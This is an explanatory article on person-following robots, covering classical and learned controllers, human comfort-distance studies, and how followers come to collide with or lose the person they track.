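# Person-following robots: keeping a learned controller at a safe distance from the person it tracks

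## What a person-following robot is and where the conflict lies

A person-following robot is a mobile robot or drone that moves to stay near one chosen person as that person walks. The robot is the follower and the person is the target. Everyone else nearby is a bystander, and a bystander the follower may mistake for the target is a distractor. The follower has no set destination because its goal moves with the target.

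Many person-following robots carry things. *Human following and guidance by autonomous mobile robots* (Eirale, Martini and Chiaberge, 2025), a review of 192 works, describes robots that carry supplies for nurses on their rounds, tools for warehouse workers, and oxygen tanks for patients with lung disease. In elder care, the robot often has a compartment for the user's belongings and can also serve as a safety monitor, according to *User-Centered Feedback Design in Person-following Robots for Older Adults* (Olatunji, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2021). *LBGP* (Nikdel, Vaughan and Chen, 2020) mentions filming a person's physical activity, and *Follow-Bench* (Ye, Situ and colleagues, 2025) adds security patrol.

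Most person-following robots stay behind the target, which is the least obtrusive position and requires the least prediction. But in experiments cited by Nikdel and colleagues, users kept looking over their shoulders, partly to check how close the robot was. A robot beside the target makes a better companion, and a wheelchair that travels next to a caregiver lets the two people talk. However, it needs room to the side, where oncoming pedestrians and door frames can get in its way. *Follow-Bench 2.0* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested four controllers in simulated crowds in both positions. They succeeded in 39 to 52% of episodes from behind and 1 to 4% from the side.

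A robot that stays ahead of the person it tracks must predict where they will go. This position suits luggage, shopping carts and guide robots such as *BUDD-e* (2025), which leads visually impaired users from a set distance in front.

### From camera image to wheel speed

A person-following robot repeats a cycle several times a second, starting with detecting people. A camera-based system uses a neural network to draw a box around each person or estimate the positions of their joints. A laser-based system searches scans taken near the floor for pairs of legs.

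The robot must then pick out its target. Olatunji and colleagues' robot takes the first person it detects. Others store features such as the colour of the target's clothes or the way the target walks, so that they can find the same person again after someone walks between them. Between detections, a tracking algorithm predicts the target's position and corrects the prediction when a new measurement arrives, so the robot can keep following when detections are briefly missing.

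The third step is to estimate the target's range and bearing, which are its distance and angle from the robot. Olatunji and colleagues mounted a depth camera on a turning base 1.5 m above the ground. Their software adds the angle of the base to the person's angle within the image, then combines the result with the distance to find the person's position. This step can also introduce errors, because a box around a person contains some background. Eirale and colleagues note that a robot that measures the wrong pixels may head for a point on the wall behind the person.

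Then the controller chooses a motion, usually a forward speed and a turning rate, and the motors execute it. By that time the person has moved, and the cycle starts again. The later steps don't correct an error made early in the cycle, so a robot that has locked on to a distractor will follow it even if its controller works correctly.

### The proportional rule

The classical way to choose the forward speed is

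v = k(d − d*)

where d is the measured distance to the target, d* the desired distance, and k a constant (the gain) that sets how strongly the robot reacts. If the target is too far away, v is positive and the robot drives forward. If the target is too close, v is negative and it backs off. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal control for person-following robots*, found that most published followers set their speed as some linear function of the gap.

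The rule is a single line in the code that Willow Garage (2011), a robotics company, wrote for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot. The default desired distance is 0.6 m and the default gain is 1 per second. With the target at 0.8 m the robot drives forward at 0.2 m/s, at 0.6 m it stands still, and at 0.4 m it reverses at 0.2 m/s. The program's tutorial, ROS's *The TurtleBot Follower Demo*, accurately refers to "objects" rather than people. The code uses whatever depth points fall inside a box in front of the camera and doesn't check identity, so the robot could also follow an office chair on wheels.

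The simple rule has a built-in lag. To keep a constant gap behind a steadily walking person, the robot must match the person's speed, which the formula gives only when d = d* + (walking speed)/k. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, the TurtleBot's defaults imply a gap of 1.6 m. The robot never reaches that gap because its code ignores everything beyond 0.8 m and stops when too few points remain, which limits its following speed to 0.2 m/s. A gain of 5 would reduce the lag to 20 cm, but a measurement error of 10 cm would then change the commanded speed by 0.5 m/s.

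Engineers have several remedies. The controller of *BUDD-e* starts from the user's own speed and adds a correction for the distance error, so a steady walk causes no lasting lag. Wang and colleagues let the desired gap grow slightly with speed, and their controller set acceleration instead of velocity. In field tests at up to 3.3 m/s, the gap then varied by no more than 37 cm, although the robot measured it with a mechanical device of jointed bars and lasers and so avoided the errors of a camera. *A Cost-Effective Person-Following System for Assistive Unmanned Vehicles with Deep Learning* (2020) replaces the single desired distance with a range. The robot advances above the upper limit, reverses below the lower one and stands still in between. In *Follow Pedro! An Infrared-based Person-Follower using Nonlinear Optimization* (2019), the robot stops when it is near enough but does not reverse,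 which is simpler but leaves it in the way of a person who steps backwards.

### Why the target is unlike any other obstacle

A robot crossing a lobby can treat a pillar and a stranger in much the same way, by leaving room around them and leaving more when it is unsure. A wide detour adds a few seconds to its trip. A person-following robot cannot treat its target this way, because it must avoid hitting the same person it is trying to reach, and a detour may make it lose sight of them.

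The following band is the range of distances at which a robot counts as following its target. *TrackVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 1 to 3 m, though the lower limit people would choose may differ. A robot closer than this risks contact with the person, while one farther away risks target loss, in which it no longer sees the person or falls too far behind. Correcting for either error moves the robot towards the other.

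The robot has little time to correct either error. Suppose it is 1 m behind a person and both are moving at 1.5 m/s, the fast end of the walking speeds in TrackVLA's simulator. If the person stops and the robot doesn't, it reaches them in two-thirds of a second. If the robot stops while the person keeps walking, the person leaves the band after one and a third seconds. Stopping is the safe fallback for most machines, but a person-following robot that stops can fall too far behind. This is usually less serious than a collision, though it may not be if the robot is carrying the person's oxygen.

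A car following another in traffic mainly has to avoid getting too close, but a person-following robot must also avoid falling too far behind. If the car in front pulls away, the driver behind can drive on, whereas a robot has nothing to do without its target. Wang, Wu and colleagues also judged that a robot has little chance of finding a lost target again. They reviewed nine models of how one car follows another and rejected most of them for person-following robots. One of the oldest traffic models makes acceleration proportional to the difference in speed. Once a robot using that model matched the target's speed, it would make no correction, whether the gap was ten centimetres or ten metres.

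Results from Follow-Bench 2.0 show the same conflict. Ye and colleagues compared six controllers that followed the target from behind. A visual tracker named OA-VAT avoided collisions most often, in 78.2% of episodes, but had the lowest success rate, 14.2%. They attribute both figures to its larger following distance, which reduced collisions but made the target easier to lose behind obstacles or past the edge of the image. However, OA-VAT differs from the other controllers in much more than distance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance. The benchmark also treats a target more than 3 m away as lost, which penalizes any system designed to follow from farther back.

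A second comparison is more closely controlled because two of the controllers shared the same perception software and the same type of planner, model predictive control (MPC), which computes the best motion over the next few moments within stated limits. One tracked the target's predicted path. The other added a search mode that shifted the robot's planned path away from nearby pedestrians once the target was out of sight. The search mode raised the share of episodes without a collision from 68.1% to 71.6% but cut the success rate from 51.6% to 38.8%. The target could already be out of reach by the time the robot finished its detour.

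### What changes when the controller is learned

A policy is the function that turns what the robot senses into a motion command. The proportional rule is a policy with two numbers, k and d*, which an engineer can read and change. A learned policy is usually a neural network with millions or billions of numbers that are set by training, and none of them is d*.

One way to train such a network is imitation learning, which adjusts the network until its output resembles the actions in recordings of the task done well. For person-following robots, these recordings often come from an oracle, a scripted controller that reads true positions from the simulator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained TrackVLA on 855,000 tracking samples, each consisting of the preceding camera frames, a description of the target and the path an expert then took. Training reduces a tracking error that measures how closely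 the network's proposed paths match the expert's. This error has no separate term for collisions or for distance to the person, so the network learns about distance only from the expert's paths.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, without being given the right action. A formula gives each step a score, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher total rewards more likely. Nikdel and colleagues trained a robot to stay ahead of a person using a reward with two parts, one for distance and one for angle. The distance part peaks at +0.25 when the robot is 1.5 m from the person. It drops to −1 when the robot is closer than 0.5 m or farther than 5 m, and reaching either limit ends the training episode.

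In between, the formula has to weigh being too close against being too far. The robot gets −0.4 at 0.6 m from the person, the same as at 2.6 m. A position directly in front of the person earns +0.5 for angle, so a robot centred 0.6 m ahead still totals +0.1. Training favours the proper distance, where the robot would get 0.75, but other terms in the sum can outweigh the penalty for being too close.

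The reward is separate from the learning algorithm, which trains the policy to maximize whatever the reward measures. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of trials with the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how far a single update can shift those probabilities. Nikdel and colleagues used a different algorithm, D4PG.

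A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs motion. It mainly improves how the user specifies the target, for example by asking the robot to follow the man in the black suit with the white belt. TrackVLA passes the instruction and up to 32 recent frames through a language model with seven billion parameters. Another module turns the output into waypoints, which are short-range positions and headings for the robot to steer through. TrackVLA repeats this process ten times a second.

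TrackVLA combines detection, identification, ranging and the choice of motion, which were separate steps in the older cycle, into one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues wanted this because errors build up when one module passes its results to the next. But combining the steps also removes the separate distance measurement. TrackVLA works from ordinary colour images and never outputs a range in metres, so anyone who wants to impose a rule about distance has to measure it another way.

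A designer can train the policy to weigh distance against other objectives, or set a fixed limit it cannot cross. Ye and colleagues point out that a robot in a lift ought to accept a smaller personal space than it would elsewhere. A policy that weighs distance against other objectives could in principle learn to do that, while a fixed limit would keep the robot out of the lift. But without a limit, the policy may give up a safe distance for better tracking. MPC can include the limit as an explicit constraint, and a designer can also place a filter between a learned policy and the motors. Either way, the limit is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on, and whenever it stops the robot, the target keeps walking and the robot falls behind.

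The elder-care robot of Olatunji and colleagues had both a following rule and a safety stop. The proportional rule set its speed, up to 1 m/s, while a separate laser scanner about 20 cm above the floor stopped it for any object within 50 cm of its core, including the person it was following. It is easy to work out how the two parts will interact when the first is a one-line rule, but much harder when it is a network with seven billion parameters that was trained without such a stop.

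## How close people let a following robot come

A following rule has to specify a distance, such as the TurtleBot's 0.6 m. Designers often look for one in proxemics, the study of how people use the space between them.

### Hall's zones

The anthropologist Edward Hall coined the term in the 1960s. He sorted the distances that people keep from each other into zones, judging them by eye in arm's lengths, and later researchers converted them into metres. Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Close Encounters*, give these figures for northern Europeans:

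| Zone | Distance | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Close intimate | 0 to 0.15 m | Lovers or close friends touching |
| Intimate | 0.15 to 0.45 m | Lovers or close friends |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Conversation between friends |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Conversation between people who are not friends |
| Public | Over 3.6 m | Public speaking |

The zones describe the distances people keep from each other, usually in conversation, where each can see what the other is doing. None of them describes one person walking behind another.

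Robot researchers still use these zones. In the Follow-Bench simulations, Ye and colleagues treat the personal zone, 0.45 to 1.2 m from the target, as the desirable place for the robot, and use the share of time it spends there as a measure of comfort. They count time spent within 0.45 m of a bystander against comfort. They warn that the zones are not universal standards, because the preferred position depends on the task, the robot's shape and the people involved. Some researchers argue that the zones are egg-shaped, or that they change as people move.

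The distance also depends on which points it is measured between. Ye and colleagues measure the gap between the edge of the robot and the edge of the person. If the robot is 60 cm across and the person 50 cm, a gap of 0.45 m puts their centres 1 m apart. If a programmer copied 0.45 m from the table and used it as the distance between centres, the robot's target position would overlap the person by 10 cm.

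### Robots that approach a standing or seated person

In the usual experiment, a robot drives towards someone, who says "stop" when it is close enough. Walters and colleagues did this in 2005 with 28 adults from their university, in a conference room furnished as a living room. They used a PeopleBot, a human-sized wheeled robot with a simple arm added. The participants first spent five to ten minutes in the room while the robot wandered around. They then walked up to it and stopped at a comfortable distance, moved as close as they physically could, and backed away until they were comfortable. After repeating this, they stood still while the robot approached them.

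About 40% of the participants walked to within 0.5 m of the robot, and about 40% let it come that close to them. People reserve roughly this distance for lovers and close friends. Walters and colleagues concluded that these participants probably did not see the robot as a social being, and may have found it no more socially interesting than a refrigerator. About 10% were uncomfortable if the robot came closer than 1.2 m, where the social zone starts.

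The 0.5 m result is limited by the robot's anti-collision system, which stopped it at that distance and which the researchers kept on for safety. Some people let the robot come all the way without saying "stop", and nobody knows how much closer they would have let it come. The measurements were also coarse, because the researchers read the distances from video to the nearest 0.25 m. They used marks on the floor that the participants could see too.

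In a separate study for the same paper, children entered a room in groups of ten and stood wherever they liked around a PeopleBot that was switched on but not moving. The 131 children in the analysis stood an average of 1.73 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.73 m. The two studies differed in almost everything else besides the participants' ages, so they don't show whether children want more room than adults. The children had not yet seen the robot move, they were watching each other as well as the robot, and there was not enough space for all ten to stand half a metre from its front.

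Average distances vary widely between later experiments. *Robots Have Needs Too*, by Mead and Matarić, lists means from earlier work that range from 0.25 m to 1.8 m. They vary partly because participants were asked different questions. People asked where they feel comfortable tend to let a robot come very near, whereas people asked for the best place to hold a conversation choose a position farther away. For the PR2, a large research robot with two arms, studies of comfort produced means of 0.25 to 0.52 m, but Mead and Matarić's own study of conversation produced a mean of 0.94 m. Neither question covers walking with a robot following behind, so it isn't obvious which distance a designer should use.

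In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people how comfortable they felt at four fixed distances from Ameca, a humanoid robot 187 cm tall with a silicone face. Participants sat facing the robot and chatted with it for three minutes at each distance. On a ten-point scale, average comfort was 8.3 at 2 m, 7.7 at both 1.5 m and 1 m, and 7.6 at 0.5 m. The overall effect of distance was statistically significant, but comfort did not differ clearly between any two distances.

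The individual ratings varied far more than the averages. One person rated their comfort at 2.5 with the robot 2 m away, while another rated it at 9.8 at half a metre. The standard deviation was about 2 points at every distance, roughly three times the difference between the highest and lowest averages. Everyone started at 2 m and moved closer for each conversation, so by the last one they had already talked to Ameca for nine minutes. Getting used to the robot may have offset some of the discomfort of being so near. Ameca also stayed in one place throughout, so the study didn't measure how people feel when a large robot approaches them.

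### What shifts the preferred distance

Familiarity tends to reduce the distance people want from a robot. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, tested 30 people as they walked up to a robot, were approached by one that drove itself, and were approached by one under remote control. Those with experience of robots or pets needed less space. Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007), in *Living with Robots*, studied people over five weeks and found that most of the change in distance came between the first and second sessions. Most of the other experiments measured people when they first met a robot, so they may overstate the distance a regular user would want. Koay and colleagues' participants also let the robot come closer when it was handing them something than when it only took spoken commands or passed by.

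How much distance people want also depends on where the robot appears to be looking, and the effect varies between people. When Takayama and Pantofaru turned the robot's head towards people's faces instead of their legs, women wanted more distance and men wanted less, so an average over both groups could show almost no effect. In *Human-robot proxemics*, Mumm and Mutlu (2011) made a humanoid robot behave either likeably or dislikeably and varied how much it looked at people. People who disliked the robot moved farther away when it looked at them more, but people who liked it did not. A person-following robot has to keep a camera on its target, who may feel stared at if the camera sits in something that resembles a head.

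Personality explains some of the remaining variation. Takayama and Pantofaru found that agreeable people went closer to robots, while people who scored high on neuroticism or had a negative attitude towards robots wanted more space when a robot approached. Walters, Dautenhahn and te Boekhorst reported that people with higher scores for a trait they called "proactiveness" stayed farther away. *A personalized robot companion?* (Syrdal, Koay and colleagues, 2007), a study of 33 people, found that men and women preferred a robot to approach from different directions, and that personality also played a part. It would be hard to build a controller from these findings, because a robot can't tell from a camera image whether somebody is agreeable. It would have to ask, or learn from how the person reacts.

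Taller and more human-like robots often need to stay farther away, according to earlier research that Kushina and colleagues review. The effect of culture is harder to judge because none of the experiments above compared people from different cultures. Hall thought of personal space as a product of culture, and the figures in the table are for northern Europeans.

People will also change their preferred distance if they have a reason to. Mead and Matarić asked 100 people to tell a robot, by speech and pointing, which of four boxes to look at, with the robot at ten distances from 0.25 to 4.75 m. The researchers set the robot in advance to respond correctly to 20 of each person's 50 instructions. The correct responses were spread evenly over the distances for some people and fell mostly around one distance for others. Afterwards, people shifted their preferred distance towards where they thought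 the robot understood them best, although they usually thought this was nearer than it was.

This is encouraging for designers, because a robot's sensors often work best from farther away than people would choose. In Mead and Matarić's earlier tests, gesture and face recognition worked adequately at 1.5 to 2.5 m, which is beyond most of the comfortable distances they list. Users may come to prefer 1.5 m if they can see that the robot tracks them better from there. But Mead and Matarić's participants were standing still and could tell at once whether the robot had understood. Someone walking ahead of a robot gets much less feedback, at least until it loses track of them.

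### When the person is walking

In the experiments so far, people stood or sat, usually with the robot in view. A person-following robot is normally behind the person, moves at their pace and stays close for the whole trip. Far less research covers this situation.

Kirby, Forlizzi and Simmons (2007), in *Natural Person-Following Behavior for Social Robots*, compared two ways of following from behind. In one, the robot always headed for the person's current position, so it cut corners. In the other, it drove along the path the person had taken. Both kept similar distances, but people found it more natural when the robot headed straight for them. Distance alone therefore doesn't fully describe how people want to be followed.

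*Speed Maps* (Cosgun, 2021) describes a robot on a Segway base that follows people at 0.9 m, which is within Hall's personal zone. Cosgun writes that this was far enough for the person to feel safe and close enough for the robot to keep track of them. However, he does not report how many people tried it, which other distances he tested or how he measured their feelings. The paper's experiments concern speed limits for driving down a corridor and for guiding a person. The 0.9 m figure is therefore a design choice that evidently worked for that robot, rather than a user-study finding about the distance people prefer.

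The following distance is also fixed at 0.9 m, although the robot's speed limit varies widely. In Cosgun's map of an office, the limit is 0.15 m/s in rooms and near blind corners, and 1.5 m/s in open corridors. If a person's sense of safety depends on the robot's speed, which is an assumption behind the map, one distance is unlikely to suit both speeds.

In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between people and a robot as they walked, although the robot was beside them, not behind. Twenty-four people aged 68 to 88 walked a ten-metre route in a hospital with TIAGo Pro, a wheeled robot with arms. They either had no contact with it, held its wrist, linked arms with it or rested a forearm on its arm. People stayed closer when they held its wrist or rested a forearm on it, and they also reported feeling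 safer, more trusting and more comfortable in these conditions. Leven and colleagues take the shorter distance as a sign of trust. The questionnaires make this plausible, but the distance alone is weak evidence, because a person holding a robot's wrist can't be more than an arm's length away.

The walk was also slow. An experimenter two metres behind drove the robot by remote control at no more than 0.5 m/s, less than half the participants' average normal walking speed of 1.16 m/s.

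People want a moving robot to react much earlier than the "stop" experiments might suggest. In *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026), 42 people walked towards a 113 cm long delivery robot travelling at 0.4 m/s in a hallway. In some trials, the robot moved to the side when the person was 8 m away. In others, it stopped or slowed at 1.2 m, a distance the researchers took from earlier work on personal space, or kept its speed and swerved only at short range. People rated the early move as safer, smoother and more polite than any alternative. In a pilot study with ten people, participants found the same move uncomfortably close at 6 m, and some found it confusing at 10 m.

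People in that study wanted to know early what the robot was going to do, and nobody wanted to stay 8 m away from it. At blind corners, where the robot could not move early, they showed no clear preference among the four behaviours. A person-following robot will also meet bystanders in hallways, but it has less freedom to move aside.

### Measuring one person's preference

Because people differ so much, several groups have tried to learn the right distance for each user. This is slow with a real robot, which has to drive up to the person many times from different directions. *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues, 2024) uses a virtual robot instead. The user looks at the room through a tablet, which adds Kuri, a small home robot, to the camera image. The virtual Kuri fetches an object and approaches. The user presses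 a button to stop it at the most comfortable distance and answers a question about the object, then the robot sets off again.

Nigro and colleagues used the answers to adjust a neural network that predicts discomfort on a scale from 0 to 100. Its inputs are the distance and angle between the robot and the person, the direction the person is facing, and the size and walls of the room. They first trained it on 1,300 scenes that other people had rated, and its average error for 24 students was 16.4 points. After they tuned it with each student's own answers for random angles of approach, the error fell to 12.0 points. It fell only to 13.9 when the software chose the most informative angles, though they had expected that method to work better.

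A comparison with the real Kuri gives a better idea of the accuracy than an error of 12 points on a discomfort scale, which can't be converted directly into centimetres. The same students also stopped the physical robot as it drove towards them at 0.33 m/s, and their average stopping distances for the two robots differed by 0 to almost 100 cm. For comparison, Hall's entire personal zone is 75 cm wide. A statistical correction reduced the difference by 58 to 88% for the students it was tested on, but fitting it requires distances collected with a real robot.

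The method also leaves out conditions specific to following a person. Nigro and colleagues considered only a stationary person, and everyone in their studies was seated. The physical robot approached from the front and sides, never from behind. The network doesn't take speed as an input, so it would predict the same discomfort whether the robot approached slowly or quickly.

Kushina and colleagues looked for a way to measure comfort without asking people about it. Their participants wore a headset that recorded their pupils and gaze during the conversations with Ameca. The researchers labelled a conversation "comfortable" if the person rated it 8 or higher, then trained several models to predict the label from the eye data, testing each model on people whose data had not been used to train it. The best was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the measurements, and it relied most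 on the smallest size the pupil reached. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that were correct with the share of real cases it found, was 0.73 out of 1.

The tree's accuracy was 67%, and the published scores imply that about 64% of the test recordings belonged to the class it was trying to detect. A program that ignored the eye data and gave every recording that label would be right 64% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.78. The eye data may still contain useful information about comfort, but this experiment is weak evidence that a robot could use them to adjust its distance. A transformer, a larger kind of neural network, had reached an F1 score of 0.87 in an earlier study of conversations between people, but reached only 0.57 with the robot. A robot following from behind can't see the person's pupils, so they would have to wear the headset.

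### Why a comfortable distance may not be safe

Ye and colleagues describe safety as an objective requirement and comfort as a subjective one. A person who says "stop" is reporting how they feel about a robot they are watching. Whether the robot can avoid hitting them depends on its speed, brakes and sensor delay and on what the person does next, most of which the person can judge only roughly, if at all.

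In Walters and colleagues' living-room study, half a metre was safe because the anti-collision system stopped the robot there, regardless of how comfortable the participants felt. If a designer chose 0.5 m as a following distance based on their answers but left out such a system, the robot would lack what made that distance safe in the study.

The robots in these experiments moved slowly, so a gap that felt generous in the laboratory may be too short to stop in when a robot is keeping up with someone on the street. Mead and Matarić's robot moved at 0.3 m/s or less, and Nigro and colleagues' at 0.33 m/s. The older people in Leven and colleagues' study normally walked at 1.16 m/s. A robot takes 1.7 seconds to cover half a metre at 0.3 m/s, but only 0.4 seconds at 1.16 m/s. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same brakes it would be about 15 times as long at the higher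 speed.

A comfortable distance can also become unsafe over time, because people let a robot come closer as they get used to it but its braking distance stays the same. A robot that keeps learning from a relaxed user could therefore keep reducing its distance until it no longer has room to stop, and the user would be happy with the distance until the first sudden halt. There is less danger when people want more distance than safety requires. The one in ten adults who wanted the PeopleBot more than 1.2 m away would have disliked being followed at 1 m, though they were not necessarily in danger at that distance.

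A sensible rule is to work out both distances and use the larger:

d* = max(d_safe, d_comfort)

Here d_safe is the gap the robot needs to stop at its current speed, and d_comfort is the smallest gap the person accepts. Personal tuning can then move the robot farther away than safety requires, but never closer. Mead and Matarić's results suggest that many users would adapt to a safe distance larger than the one they first preferred, particularly if they could see that the robot worked better there.

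An average is a poor choice for d_comfort when the robot doesn't know its user. The "stop" experiments measure the nearest distance a person will tolerate, so a robot can stay farther away without violating it. If half of the users accept 0.7 m or less, a robot that follows everyone at 0.7 m is too close for the other half. At 1.2 m, it would have satisfied about 90% of the adults in Walters and colleagues' study, although with 28 participants the remaining 10% is three people. TrackVLA counts following as successful at 1 to 3 m, a range that includes 1.2 m but not the half metre that many of those adults accepted. Following from farther away does increase the risk of losing the target.

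## How a follower comes to strike the person it follows

A robot with a sensible following distance can still hit the person it follows, because it acts on an estimate of where that person is. The estimate may be out of date, give the wrong distance, or be of someone else's position.

These faults usually end with the robot losing the person. In *TrackWAM* (Gong, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a learned policy failed in 110 of 1,405 simulated episodes with one person to follow. In 66 of those failures, the person got too far away. Only about ten ended in a collision, defined in the benchmark as the robot coming within 0.5 m of its target. Whether a fault leads to loss or contact often depends on the direction of the error and on what the person does next.

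### The target stops or turns back

A robot 1 m behind a fast walker has two-thirds of a second to react if the person stops, and half that if the person turns round and walks back.

Predicting the person's position between detections can make a collision more likely just after the person stops. The prediction often extrapolates from their earlier walking, so the predicted position keeps moving ahead of them. A controller that aims for that position won't brake until new measurements correct it.

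The robot may also be facing the wrong way to avoid the person. A robot with ordinary wheels can only drive forwards or backwards along its heading, so in the middle of a turn it can't back straight away from someone coming towards it. In a corridor test in *Context Aware Robot Navigation using Interactively Built Semantic Maps* (2017), the gap between robot and person shrank to about 0.75 m when the person turned back while the robot was rotating on the spot.

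Learned controllers have the same problem. Gong and colleagues tested several on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, along an indoor route with narrow passages and S-shaped turns. One of them, a small vision-language-action (VLA) model called OmTrackVLA, completed the route but stopped too close to the person.

### The estimated distance is wrong

A single camera doesn't measure distance directly. One common method compares the person's height in the image with an assumed real height:

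Z = fH/h

Here Z is the distance to the person, H is the person's assumed height, and f and h are the camera's focal length and the person's height in the image, both in pixels. If H is set to 1.7 m and the person is a child 1.12 m tall, the calculated distance is 52% too large. A robot set to stay 1.5 m away would settle about 1 m from the child.

Neural networks learn typical body sizes from their training images instead of using one fixed height, but the same ambiguity affects them. Zhu, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *MetricPose*, placed a simulated child-sized figure, 1.12 m tall, at 2 to 5 m from a camera and estimated the distance with SAM 3D Body, an existing model that reconstructs a body from one image. At 5 m the average error was between 4.2 and 4.5 m, and it grew roughly in proportion to the distance. If the model overestimated by the same proportion at close range, a robot using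 it to stay 1.5 m away would end up about 0.8 m from a child of that height.

The problem also appears with real children. In recordings of toddlers, SAM 3D Body placed the joints an average of 2 m from their true positions, compared with 11 cm for adults in the same scenes.

Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first also gave the program the camera's height and the direction of gravity, so it could work out where the floor was and use the position of the feet. This reduced the error at 5 m to between 0.8 and 1.6 m. It worked better the higher the camera was, so it helps less on robots that are close to the ground. The second gave the program measured depth, which reduced the error to about 7 cm at every distance they tested, even when the feet were out of frame. The simulator supplied perfect depth readings, so a real sensor would do somewhat worse.

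The height method has another weakness at close range, because the person no longer fits in the image. EVT-Bench, the simulated benchmark that came with TrackVLA, puts the camera 0.72 m above the ground. Its standard image is 640 by 480 pixels with a horizontal view of 90°, so a level camera 0.8 m from a person captures nothing above 1.32 m, and an adult's head and neck are missing.

This also puts a lower limit on the range estimate. That camera has a focal length of 320 pixels, and a person can't appear taller than the image, which is 480 pixels high. With an assumed height of 1.7 m, the formula therefore never gives a distance below 1.13 m, however close the robot comes. A robot that uses the proportional rule with a desired distance of 1 m would keep creeping forward until it touched the person.

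Researchers have known for some time that a robot's camera may not see the whole person. Some earlier systems located the person from the neck, assuming it was always visible, and *Robot Person Following Under Partial Occlusion* (2023) uses whichever joints the camera can still see. *Following Closely* (2022) estimates distance from the person's width instead of their height, which works without a view of the whole body. Its overall error was below 0.5 m, which is still large for a robot that follows at 1 m. A person also looks narrower when they turn sideways, so a program that assumes a fixed width will place them too far away.

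Images can also make commercial tracking drones misjudge their distance from a target, according to *FlyTrap* (2025).

Gong and colleagues measured how errors of this kind affect collisions. In one version of their policy, a simulated ultra-wideband radio, which locates a tag the person carries, supplied the target's distance and direction. With exact readings, 2.4% of episodes ended in a collision. Random errors of typically 10 cm and 5° made little difference, but errors of 50 cm and 15° raised the collision rate to 8.3% and cut the success rate from 92.5% to 83.6%. The experiment changed distance and direction errors together, so it can't show which mattered more. The errors were also new at every step, so they could partly cancel out over time, whereas an error from a child's height stays the same from one step to the next.

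Surprisingly, the policy collided less often without the radio, in 0.7% of episodes. Gong and colleagues think exact positions led the policy to take more direct paths towards the person. So an accurate range prevents collisions only if the policy uses it to keep its distance.

### The robot follows somebody else

Switching to a distractor is dangerous partly because it changes the measured distance to the target. Suppose the target is 1.5 m ahead and a stranger in similar clothes is 4 m ahead in the same direction. If the robot locks on to the stranger, the gap appears to have grown by 2.5 m, so the robot speeds up towards the stranger with its real target in the way. Whether it hits the target then depends on how well it avoids bystanders. The stranger is also at risk, and has no reason to expect a robot.

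A robot can pick the wrong person before it starts to move. Gong and colleagues used several programs to pick out the target in the first image of each of 1,405 episodes with distractors. The best, a vision-language model given a description of the target, chose the wrong person in 43 episodes (3.1%). A standard person detector, which can't use a description, returned the person it detected most confidently and was wrong in 27.5% of episodes.

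Gong and colleagues' camera-only policy can't correct itself after starting on the wrong person, because it compares every later image with a picture of the person it started with. The version with the radio followed the right person in 28 of 29 episodes that started on the wrong one. These episodes were chosen from those the policy could complete when it started on the right person, so the rate would probably be lower in general.

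A low camera adds to the confusion because it captures mostly legs. In an outdoor run with the Go2, the target wore black trousers, and two of the policies mainly confused the target with the two distractors who also wore black trousers.

Rollo, Zunino and colleagues (2023), in *FollowMe*, tried to make switches rare by accepting more missed detections. Their wheeled robot first watches the target for a few seconds and records their typical appearance and how much it varies. It then accepts someone as the target only if their appearance is close enough to that record. In a test on stored images, the program found the target in 91% of the images that showed them, and 96% of its matches were correct. Rollo and colleagues preferred this balance because a robot can briefly ignore a missed detection, while a wrong match is hard to filter out.

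Better identification of the target seems to reduce collisions but not eliminate them. In *DobotTrack* (2026), a VLA model that learned only from recorded paths collided in 16.5% of simulated episodes with distractors. When training also required it to outline the target in the image, the collision rate fell to 12.0% and the success rate rose from 55.9% to 61.3%. When training required it to draw a box around the target as well, the success rate rose to 63.7%, but the collision rate rose to 13.2%.

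### The robot keeps driving after it loses sight

A follower that stopped whenever somebody walked in front of the camera would be useless, so most keep driving for a while towards the target's predicted position. The robot can't correct that prediction while the target is hidden, so if the target has stopped behind the passer-by, the robot keeps driving towards the target without detecting the stop.

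Rollo and colleagues dealt with this by limiting how far the robot can travel blind. Their tracking program keeps predicting the target's position for up to 3 seconds without a detection, after which the robot stops and turns on the spot to search. It also stops whenever the estimated position is within a safety circle, whose radius is

d_safe = 1.4 × v_max × t_exp

where v_max is the robot's top speed and t_exp is the time before the prediction expires. At 0.3 m/s and 3 seconds, the robot can cover 0.9 m before it stops, and the extra 40% brings the radius to about 1.25 m. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) describes the same rule.

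Rollo and colleagues write that this removes any chance of a collision. That holds only if the person stands still and the robot moves slowly. A person who steps back half a metre uses up the whole margin. At 1.5 m/s, the same 3 seconds would require a circle of 6.3 m, twice the upper limit of TrackVLA's following band. To keep the circle at 1.25 m at that speed, the robot would have to abandon its prediction after 0.6 seconds, about the time a passer-by takes to cross the view.

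A learned policy has no timeout that an engineer can set to stop the robot after it loses sight of the person. The policy may also have learned to keep moving in that situation, if its training examples include an oracle pursuing a target that the camera can't see.

Losing the target completely is safer for the person, because a robot that has moved away can't hit them. Gong and colleagues make this point about a simple tracker with a classical controller, which collided in only 4.6% of episodes with distractors but followed the person just 42% of the time. Their own policy collided at a similar rate, 5.2%, and followed the person 80% of the time.

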